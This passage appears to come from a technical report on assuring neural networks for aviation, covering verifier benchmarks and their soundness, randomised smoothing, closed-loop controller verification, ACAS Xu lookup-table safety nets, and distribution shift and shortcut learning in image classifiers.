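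A 2025 benchmark on classifying small photographs shows how a false proof can escape notice. Under the strict check of counterexamples, NNV received credit for 190 proofs on the 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. These total more than 200, so on at least 19 instances both tools earned points even though one had "proved" a property that the other had "refuted". When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth in judging counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs became errors, and NNV, which had ranked first on the benchmark, fell to a score of zero. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors.

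A benchmark with few known counterexamples can hide unsoundness in the same way. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image network, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The benchmark excluded most instances with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" might also have scored 200. Other benchmarks are better at catching such errors. SoundnessBench, for example, contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches rarely find, and α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer of 2026 was on that benchmark.

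Vibecheck, the runner-up, had no wrong answers, although its two developers had an AI programming agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, write it over two months. Its record is good evidence that it is reliable on similar problems. It also means that expertise in building verifiers is no longer so scarce, and that assessors will probably see more verifiers whose code no person has read closely.

### Size, difficulty and accuracy

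The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its instances each time. Some of these allowed only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units unable to switch. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 weights but were much harder. Whether a proof is feasible therefore depends less on the number of weights than on the size of the input set and the number of units that can switch within it.

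The benchmark most like the runway detector uses a simplified version of the YOLO object detector. The property is that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved this for 66 of 72 instances, but the images were only 52 pixels wide. At that resolution, a runway that is 30 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image would be less than one pixel wide. The benchmark with the largest input had 1.2 million input values per instance, about as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. The tools proved none of its six instances and found counterexamples for all of them.

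Developers can make a network's properties easier to prove by including a bound on its worst-case error in the loss, so that training favours weights that give tight bounds. Results for some of the best such networks appear below. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the answer.

| Data set | Permitted change in each pixel value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
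|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten categories, and ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of them correctly. A change of 2/255 is two brightness levels, which people can hardly see. The developers gave up a good deal of accuracy to protect against such changes, and a company whose detector has to find runways reliably would probably not accept that loss. Even these networks are slow to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images.

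### Certificates from random noise

For networks too large for such proofs, engineers can use randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed rigorously in 2019. Suppose a network decides only whether an image contains a runway. The smoothed version makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes the majority answer.

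Let the noise follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suppose the network answers "runway" on a noisy copy with probability p, where p is more than one half. Now someone changes the image by a distance d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values. The noisy copies of the old and new images overlap, so the probability of "runway" can't drop suddenly. In the worst case, all the noisy images with the wrong answer lie on the side towards which the image moved. Even then, the probability is at least

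Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This stays above one half as long as

d < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

so no smaller change can alter the smoothed network's answer.

Engineers estimate p by sampling because nobody can compute it exactly. If the network classifies all 2,995 noisy copies as "runway", the zero-failure formula gives 95 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.999. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, this is about 0.002 per value, or half a brightness level, but a change to a single value can be as large as 0.77.

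The method only requires running the network, so it works for any architecture. But the certificate is probabilistic, and it applies to the smoothed network instead of the original. The company would have to install the smoothed version, which has to find runways in many heavily noised copies of every camera image. The runway detector outputs an outline instead of a yes or no, so its developers would need a variant of the method for numerical outputs.

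### Controllers in a feedback loop

A proof about a single output doesn't show what happens when that output affects the next input. If a network controls a car's acceleration, each command changes the speed and distance that the network receives a moment later. Engineers can verify the whole loop by following a set of possible states through time. They start with all permitted positions and speeds and compute bounds on the network's commands. Then they use the equations of motion to compute every state the car could reach by the next command, and repeat the process from those states.

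*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of four tools applied them to 12 such systems. In the cruise-control example, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tools have to show that the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. That distance is 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The controller has five layers of 20 units and issues a command every 0.1 seconds, so the tools have to account for 50 successive commands. The leading car may start anywhere within a 20-metre range, but each car's starting speed may vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

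The starting sets are narrow because errors accumulate. If the bounds in each round widened the set of states by an unnecessary 5 per cent, the set would be more than 11 times as wide as necessary after 50 rounds. The tool might then report that a collision is possible when it isn't. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces helps, but every piece needs its own calculation. The controllers are therefore tiny compared with VGG-16. The collision-avoidance system VerticalCAS, used earlier to illustrate coverage, consists of nine networks with 100 hidden units each. Although these networks are small, the model also includes the pilot, who may choose among several accelerations after each piece of advice.

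ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition without a ranking, and its organisers warn that the choice of problems may favour some tools. The results also depend on how each tool models the system. One of the four, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously, but the real controller holds each command until the next one, so a proof under that assumption applies to a system slightly different from the real car.

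### Rounding errors and proof certificates

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

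The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples that violated a property on one computer did not violate it on another. In 2026, they required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set, and they recomputed its output with a fixed software setup. If the recomputed output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not count the result against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdicts reproducible but does not settle which are right, because the reference computer also rounds.

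Engineers can allow for rounding on the onboard computer by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one they need. If the output must stay below 1.5 and they can show that rounding changes it by at most 0.001, it is enough to prove that the exact output stays below 1.499. The verifier must also allow for rounding in its own calculations. PyRAT's developers say that it does this on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, which most of the fastest tools use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers work on a copy of the network in ONNX, a standard file format whose documentation doesn't define all its operations mathematically. The copy may therefore differ from the network that the company installs.

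Bugs in the verifier are a separate risk. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a result of "proved" doesn't include steps that an assessor can check. A proof certificate would provide them. For the first worked example, it could consist of the split on x1 ≥ x2 and the bound of 1 in each case. A small independent program could confirm these steps without knowing how the verifier found them. For a large network, the certificate may list a vast number of cases, but checking them is still simpler than finding them. Requiring certificates is still a long-term goal for VNN-COMP, so assessors should at least run two independently developed verifiers on the same property. This catches many errors, but tools that share a library for computing bounds, as α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple do, may share its bugs.

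### How this compares with proofs about ordinary code

Researchers who verify hand-written software have a longer-running competition, SV-COMP. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C Java and SV LIB* (2026) reports on its 15th edition, which covered C and Java programs and 254 tasks in a new format, SV-LIB. SV-COMP is ahead of VNN-COMP in that its organisers also evaluate validators, which are separate programs that check the evidence a verifier supplies with its answer.

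In theory, ordinary code is harder to verify than a neural network. A program can contain loops that run for an unknown number of rounds, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. A typical ReLU network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so branch and bound always finishes eventually. But a programmer usually writes a loop for a reason that a proof can use. For example, if a counter starts at zero and stops at the length of a list, a tool can prove that the program never reads past the end, however long the list is. A network's weights don't provide a similar shortcut, so the verifier has to calculate with their individual values.

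The two kinds of tools also prove different things. Software verifiers mostly check for errors that are wrong in any program, such as reading memory that doesn't belong to it, or check conditions that a programmer wrote into the code. Proving that a program never reads past the end of an image buffer doesn't require a definition of a runway. These tools can therefore examine the code that runs a detector, and Khlaaf and Ryan found real memory errors in such code in YOLO. A network's arithmetic is nearly free of such errors, and the properties that matter for its intended use are hard to write down. The percentages of tasks solved in the two competitions therefore can't be compared.

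### From known images to an operating domain

Most proofs about vision networks concern local robustness. For a known image x̂ and small limits ε and δ, the verifier proves that

if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

where ‖·‖ measures distance, often as the largest change in any one number. Researchers use such sets because nobody has a mathematical definition of all the images that a network will meet. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

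Like a metamorphic relation, the formula requires only consistency, which is much less than correctness, so engineers also have to require the right answer on x̂, as certified accuracy does. The more serious problem is that each region covers very little of the operating domain. Suppose a proof allows every pixel value to change by two brightness levels. At 70 metres per second, the aircraft moves 2.3 metres between images. With the camera described earlier, the runway at 1 km then widens by about a fifth of a pixel, or a tenth at each edge. If asphalt and grass differ by 100 levels, pixels along the edges change by about 10. So the proof for one image doesn't even cover the next image of the same approach, let alone the same runway in haze. Certifying every image in the test set would still leave nearly all of the operating domain unproved.

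Researchers who favour formal verification can reply that this is a weakness of the input sets, not of proof. When the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can describe a region of the operating domain directly, as they did for ACAS Xu. Collins Aerospace supplied another example, a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. An engineer can understand all of the properties to be proved. Some require the estimate to lie in a certain range whenever the readings lie in given ranges, and others require it to move in the right direction when readings worsen. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17.

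For cameras, engineers first have to translate a physical change into a set of images. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for a robot's camera by using a detailed three-dimensional map of a room to find the lowest and highest value each pixel takes when the camera moves slightly. In 2026, the best tools proved 93 of the 100 instances and found counterexamples for six. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction. At that scale, covering the 2.7 km of one landing approach would take 135 million proofs, even with everything else held fixed. The image of a distant runway changes more slowly than that of a nearby room, so the steps could be longer, but distance is only one parameter in the domain table.

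A learned scene model can cover larger changes. The model is a second network, called a generator, that engineers train to produce a camera image from a few numbers. They connect it to the network they want to verify, and the verifier treats the two as a single network whose inputs are those numbers. In one benchmark, the generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. The property to prove is that the steering network's output stays close to a simple linear formula. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. Because there are so few inputs, engineers can divide their whole range into small boxes and try to prove the property in each.

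In a similar benchmark, the generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The two best tools of 2026 proved that the estimate stays near the requested distance in only 8 of 21 instances and found counterexamples in 12. Such a counterexample doesn't show which network is at fault, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

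The same ambiguity affects the proofs. They cover every image the generator can produce, but a generator trained on pictures without tyre marks or wet concrete may never produce images that show them. Engineers can compare the generator's images with real ones, but only for a sample of conditions. For the runway detector, a proof could rule out failures between the tested distances and angles, as long as evidence from flights shows that the generator's images are close enough to what the camera records.

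## Checking every case when a full specification exists

For aircraft collision avoidance, a computer has already worked out the right answer for each input and saved it in a table, so engineers can run a neural network on every entry and compare the results. They can't do this for a runway detector, because nobody can list every image it might receive, let alone the right outline for each.

### Why the table needs compressing

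ACAS Xu, the system whose 45 networks serve as a benchmark for verifiers, began as a lookup table. The table describes an encounter by seven quantities: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers allowed each quantity only certain values. For every combination of these values, called a grid point, the table holds a score for each of the five possible pieces of advice.

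A computer calculates the scores by looking one second ahead. The score of advice a in state s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected best score one second later)

where R penalises near collisions and unnecessary alerts, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The computer starts with every score at zero and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. In flight, the system gives the advice with the highest score.

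*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that this calculation produced hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores change smoothly shrank the table 180-fold, to 120 million points. With five four-byte scores at each point, it still takes 2.4 GB. Older avionics could hold about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. The network took up 2.4 MB and gave the same advice as the table at 98 per cent of the grid points.

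An average like this can hide errors where they matter most. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 benchmark networks with the full tables. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 per cent of states where it advised no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it advised a turn. The networks were trained on an early version of the table, so later changes to it may explain part of the gap.

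The table is a complete specification for such a network because it lists the right advice at every grid point. Pagetti (2022) calls this the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)". A surrogate model is a network that stands in for something engineers already have.

### Storing the disagreements

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use the table to correct every error the network makes on the grid. They worked with two open-source systems inspired by early ACAS prototypes, which come from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS, the VerticalCAS of earlier examples, advises climbs and descents. Engineers build and use a safety net as follows:

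1. They train the networks on the table.
2. They run every grid point through the right network and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, they save the grid point and the table's advice in a small table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the small table. If the point is there, the system gives the stored advice. Otherwise it runs the network.

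The combined system then gives the table's advice at every grid point.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points to store (calculated) | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored points | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
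| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The number of stored points is the share of disagreements times the number of grid points. This is about 7,500 for HCAS (0.35 per cent of 2,151,680) and about 814,000 for VCAS (2.23 per cent of 36,481,185).

The quality of the networks affects only the size of the system. Even a network with random weights would give the right advice at every grid point once the engineers stored all its errors, but the table of errors would be nearly as long as the original table. Christensen and colleagues tried many network designs to keep the table of errors short. Networks with three to five hidden layers did best, and training them to name the best advice instead of reproducing all the scores typically shortened the table at least tenfold.

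Julian and Kochenderfer give the sizes of the HCAS and VCAS score tables as 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the safety nets are about eight and five times smaller. Christensen and colleagues instead compare the safety nets with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need. That makes the reductions about 860-fold and 18-fold, but ACAS X is much more complex than HCAS or VCAS.

Even that comparison favors the safety nets, because they no longer contain the scores. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take 2.15 MB for HCAS and 36.5 MB for VCAS, in each case less than the safety net as built. The safety nets are larger mostly because of how the software stores their points, which take about 280 bytes each in VCAS. Storing each point and its advice as a four-byte code would shrink the VCAS safety net to about 5 MB.

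Engineers can also compress the table exactly without a network. Boniol and colleagues turned each ACAS Xu table into a diagram of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the state. The diagram stores identical branches only once, which saves a lot of space because neighbouring states usually get the same advice. This reduced each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. Dropping the scores made the tables about ten times smaller, and the diagram accounts for the rest of the reduction. The researchers checked the resulting program against every entry. When a complete specification exists, developers should therefore have to explain why they need a network.

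### Checking boxes instead of points

An earlier safety net covered the space between grid points too. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the encounters into boxes whose corners are grid points. For each box, they tried to prove that

advice the network can give anywhere in the box ⊆ advice the table gives at its corners

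If the value at every corner of a box is "strong left", the network must output "strong left" throughout the box. When the proof failed, the box was added to the safety net, and the system used the table there.

A bound-propagation tool settled the easy boxes in about 15 minutes, and complete solvers then took 48 to 63 hours on the rest. To keep the work manageable, the study fixed the two aircraft's speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which reduced the number of boxes from about 36.8 million to 304,000. It also covered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation.

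The proof is weaker where the table gives different advice at different corners of a box, as it does in about 13 per cent of the boxes. If the advice is "strong left" at one corner and "strong right" at another, the network may output either anywhere in the box. Some freedom is reasonable, because the table doesn't specify where between the corners the advice should change.

Rounding a network's inputs removes the need for such proofs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposed rounding inputs before the network runs, so that it can receive only a limited number of distinct inputs. Jia and Rinard ran a network on all 860,672 possible inputs in 0.87 seconds, while a verifier took 171 seconds to check a single property of the same network without rounding. Their method works for any architecture. It also avoids the floating-point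 errors that affect verifiers, if engineers run the check on the installed version or an exact simulation of it.

That condition matters for safety nets as well. If two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores, the onboard computer may select a different one from the workstation that built the small table, and the system would then give wrong advice at a point missing from the table. Engineers can rule this out by repeating the check on the onboard computer. Checking all the VCAS points takes about 28 minutes at the speed Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation processor, so even a computer 100 times slower would finish in two days.

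### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues claim 100 per cent correct outputs "across the entire discretized input space", meaning at every grid point. Because the system rounds every measured state to the nearest grid point, the pilot always gets the table's advice for that point. The guarantee doesn't cover whether that advice suits the aircraft's actual position.

HCAS has a grid point for every 9 degrees of direction, so rounding to the nearest one can misplace the other aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 8,000 feet, that is about 630 feet sideways, which is more than the 500 feet of horizontal separation used to define a near collision. Christensen and colleagues describe rounding as a deliberate departure from the original tables, which they say interpolate between grid points. However, Julian and colleagues write that their table also used the nearest grid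 point, so the safety net may be no coarser in this respect than the system it replaces.

Dropping the scores is a more serious limitation. When sensor readings are uncertain, ACAS Xu evaluates several possible states and chooses the advice with the best weighted total score. When several other aircraft are nearby, it combines the scores for each. A system that stores only the best advice can't do either, and Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams can't directly handle more than one other aircraft. The table of best advice is therefore a complete specification only for an encounter with one aircraft whose position and speed are known.

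HCAS also fixes both aircraft speeds at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Two studies of whole encounters suggest that fixing the speeds this way leaves out important cases. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HCAS avoids near collisions when its own aircraft flies at 200 feet per second and the other at 185, as long as both turn within narrow limits. When they made the speeds equal, as Christensen and colleagues do, they could no longer prove this with the same method. This doesn't show that a collision would happen, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go.

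Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from every possible near collision to see whether an encounter could lead there. With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. When they allowed the full range of speeds, they usually needed less than a minute to find an encounter that actually led to a near collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors and another aircraft that flies straight. In one encounter, the network turned its own aircraft back into the other's path. Random testing would rarely find such encounters, since a batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude contained only about 17 near collisions.

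Bak and Tran's result shows why checking one pair of speeds is weak evidence about others. Damour and colleagues justified their fixed speeds by saying that these speeds usually represent the worst case and that decisions are similar for slower aircraft. That assumption needs checking, because many of Bak and Tran's unsafe encounters involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. However, Bak and Tran tested networks without a safety net, so their result doesn't show that the ACAS Xu table has the same faults.

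A grid covering the full standard would be far larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate about 1.2 billion states for each part of ACAS Xu, compared with 53,792 for each HCAS network. Checking them all would still be feasible, taking one processor about 11 days for 40 parts at 20 microseconds per state. Storing the errors could be harder. If the networks' outputs still differed from the table at 0.35 per cent of points, the safety net would need about 168 million entries. At 13 bytes each, these would take 2.2 GB, more than four times the memory of the 512 MB flight computer the researchers cite. The researchers present their results as a demonstration of the method and warn against reading the sizes as estimates for a certified system.

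### When the table is wrong

Exhaustive checking verifies the network against the table, but someone still has to validate the table. Boniol and colleagues checked ten properties from *Reluplex* on the ACAS Xu tables, and four of them failed on at least one table. Earlier researchers had proved several of these on some of the networks. Either the tables give bad advice in some states, or the properties demand something that a good system shouldn't always do. Boniol and colleagues leave open whether the tables or the properties should count as the ground truth.

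A network can do better than its specification. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues' first network had a near-collision rate of 1.27 in 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. They attribute this to the network varying smoothly between grid points, where the table jumps. A safety net removes the network's departures from the table at grid points, whether harmful or helpful, and rounding removes the smoothness. I think losing these improvements is usually acceptable, because experts have reviewed the table as part of a standard, but nobody has reviewed the improvements.

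### Training on the test set

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested the network on the whole table, which it is meant to memorise. Testing on the training data would normally invalidate the result, because engineers need to know how a network performs on unseen inputs, but here every input, after rounding, is in the table. The test covers every case instead of a sample, so it needs no confidence level, and the generalisation gap that EASA asks developers to bound is zero on the grid.

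This reasoning fails if the component can receive an input that isn't in the table. A runway detector could memorise all 2,995 of its test images and still miss the runway in a new image. Rounding doesn't help with images, because even a greyscale picture of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁰ possible versions.

### Other components with a complete specification

Exhaustive checking requires a right answer for every input and few enough inputs to try them all. Components that replace lookup tables are the best candidates. Damour and colleagues describe compressing such tables with networks as an emerging trend in control and navigation systems. The Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruise levels probably has a right answer for every input, but its developers could check every case only if they rounded the inputs coarsely enough.

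Controllers computed on a grid can meet both conditions. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (2023) starts with a controller that has a formal guarantee, trains a network to imitate it, and stores valid commands for every state where the network gives an invalid one. A state may have several valid commands, and the network has to find only one.

A specification can also define which actions are safe in every situation without naming the best one. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) draws on an earlier proof of which vertical advice is safe in which situations. It analyzes vertical collision-avoidance networks and finds one that told a climbing pilot to descend when that was unsafe. Such a specification applies to continuous states, so engineers don't have to round them, but they need a proof instead of a list of cases.

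## Judging whether a result holds under other conditions

A proof or an exhaustive check covers every input in a defined set, so it still holds if some of those inputs become more common. A failure rate from a sample of images applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled.

Three kinds of distribution shift can keep a valid result from holding under other conditions. The same conditions may occur in different proportions, as at an airport with more haze. New conditions may appear, such as snow on the runway. The correct answer for the same image may also change, for example if one customer's guidance software needs the start of the asphalt and another's needs the painted threshold. Different proportions require only a new calculation, but new conditions require new tests, and a new definition of the correct answer requires new labels.

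### The same conditions in a different mix

Suppose 90 per cent of the runway detector's test images show clear air and 10 per cent show haze, still within the permitted visibility. The detector fails on 1 per cent of the clear images and 10 per cent of the hazy ones, so its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

At a coastal airport, 40 per cent of approaches are clear and 60 per cent are hazy. The failure rate of the same detector there is

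0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%

A trained component normally has a much higher error rate under rare conditions than under common ones. The National Academies committee explains that training keeps overall error low by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. Its example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with many military veterans or rural patients.

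Calculating a new average from old results is called reweighting. Engineers can also reweight image by image, as they do after deliberately oversampling low sun. They weight each image by q/p, where p is its condition's share in the test and q is its share in use. Here a clear image counts 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44 times and a hazy one 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 times, so the result depends heavily on a few hazy images. In a test of 2,995 images, about 300 would be hazy, and the 95 per cent margin of error would grow from about half a percentage point with the original mix to about two points with the new one.

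Reweighting also assumes that haze is the same at both places. Suppose the detector fails on 5 per cent of images in thin haze and 25 per cent in thick haze, and a quarter of the hazy test images are thick. Its failure rate on hazy test images is then 10 per cent, as above. If half of the haze at the coastal airport is thick, the detector fails on 15 per cent of hazy images there, and its overall failure rate is 9.4 per cent instead of 6.4 per cent. Engineers can avoid this error by using finer bins, but each bin then contains fewer images.

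### The total variation bound

Sometimes the engineers know only the overall failure rate. They can still limit how much it could change by using the total variation distance between the test inputs, with distribution P, and the inputs in use, with distribution Q. This distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any set of inputs A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

The images on which the detector fails form one such set, F. The failure rate is P(F) in the test and Q(F) in use. If the correct answer for each image stays the same, F stays the same too, and so

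|Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

For the coastal airport, hazy images make up 10 per cent of the test and 60 per cent of the images in use. If clear and hazy images each look the same at both places, no other set of images has a larger difference in probability, so the distance is 50 percentage points. The bound therefore allows a failure rate of up to 51.9 per cent, although the real change is only 4.5 percentage points.

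The bound is this loose because it uses no information about the detector. A detector that failed on every hazy image and no clear ones would reach it exactly, going from 10 to 60 per cent. If the engineers know that the failure rate in every condition lies between 1 and 10 per cent, they can multiply the distance by that range:

50 points × (0.10 − 0.01) = 4.5 points

With two conditions, this gives the exact change. With many, it gives a limit, even when nobody knows which ones are difficult.

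Engineers also have no good way to measure the distance between two collections of photographs. Two samples from the same airport will contain no identical images, so comparing them directly would make them look completely different. Comparing the bins of a domain table is easier, but it can miss differences within a bin and so understate the distance. The bound is most useful for small, well-understood changes. If 2 per cent of the mix moves from one condition to another, the failure rate can't rise by more than 2 percentage points, however bad the detector is in the new condition.

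### New conditions and new answers

Reweighting fails for a condition that was absent from the test, because p is zero and q/p is undefined. Suppose snow covers the runway on 5 per cent of approaches and the rest follow the original mix. The detector might handle all of the snowy approaches or none of them, so its overall failure rate is between 0.95 × 1.9% = 1.8% and 1.8% + 5% = 6.8%. The engineers can narrow this range only by testing in snow or by excluding snow from the domain.

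The National Academies committee lists moving from simulation to reality as a separate cause of distribution shift. It also describes many applications as "open worlds", in which new kinds of vehicles, objects or diseases appear even when the system stays within its domain. Engineers cannot identify these in advance by comparing written descriptions of two domains, so they have to detect some of them while the system is in service.

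A change in the correct answer is harder to notice because the images can look the same. At some airports, the asphalt begins well before the painted threshold. If the customer needs the threshold, a detector trained to mark the start of the asphalt will be wrong on every image of such a runway.

Engineers can extend the bound to cover a change in the labelling rule. An output that is wrong under the new rule was either already wrong under the old rule or belongs to an image on which the two rules disagree. If the rules disagree on 3 per cent of the customer's images, the new rule can add at most three percentage points to the failure rate. Someone has to compare the labelling instructions to find that figure, because no measurement of the images will reveal it.

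### A second test set for ImageNet

Even researchers who try to keep everything the same can get a different result. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website as the originals, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions.

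Classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points. The one with the best original score fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent. Chance could explain only about one point, given the size of the new test set. Another possible cause was that developers had spent years tuning their classifiers to the original test images. In that case, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. Instead, the new accuracy followed the old one closely:

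new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Since 1.11 is greater than 1, better classifiers lost slightly less accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they reproduced the original scores almost exactly.

The classifiers date from 2018 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones. But the cause would be just as hard to see today, because both test sets contained the same categories of photographs from the same source, and a domain table would have had no row for how carefully the workers had selected them. The ranking of the classifiers barely changed, which suggests that a test on similar images is more reliable for choosing between two networks than for estimating their failure rates.

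### Shortcut learning

A network has learned a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has little to do with the task, such as snow in the background of bear photos. The shortcut also works on held-out images from the same source, so it raises the network's score on an ordinary test.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and compared the results by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an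 AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1.

| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The network trained on both sources looks by far the best only when it is tested on the combined X-rays. When the researchers tested it on each hospital's X-rays separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained at one place. It did so well on the combined X-rays largely because it could distinguish the hospitals. Radiologists had found pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2 per cent of those from NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per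 cent of held-out X-rays from the two sources.

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation. They built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When the cases were divided equally, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on new X-rays from those hospitals but did not improve in Indiana.

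Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the results there are imprecise. The networks trained at a single place did not do significantly worse in Indiana, but this is weak evidence that their performance held. The three sources also labeled their X-rays by different methods, so some of the differences in results may come from differences in what counted as a correct answer.

The runway detector's engineers could run similar checks. If most of the hazy images come from one airport, they should score the detector on each airport separately as well as on all of them together. They could also train a second network to identify the airport from the image. If that network fails, the detector probably isn't using the airport as a shortcut, but success would show only that the shortcut is available, not that the detector uses it.

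### Underspecification

Sometimes several rules fit the data equally well, and some of them are perfectly reasonable. Suppose a runway's edge has two clues in every image, the painted side line and the border between asphalt and grass. A network might combine them like this:

edge = a × (position of the paint) + (1 − a) × (position of the border)

If the painted line and the edge of the asphalt coincide at every airport in the training and test sets, the output is the same for every value of a. The loss is the same too, so the random starting weights may determine which value the network learns, and networks with different values would get identical test scores. At an airport where the asphalt extends 7 metres beyond the painted line, a network with a = 1 still finds the line, while a network with a = 0 is 7 metres off on each side.

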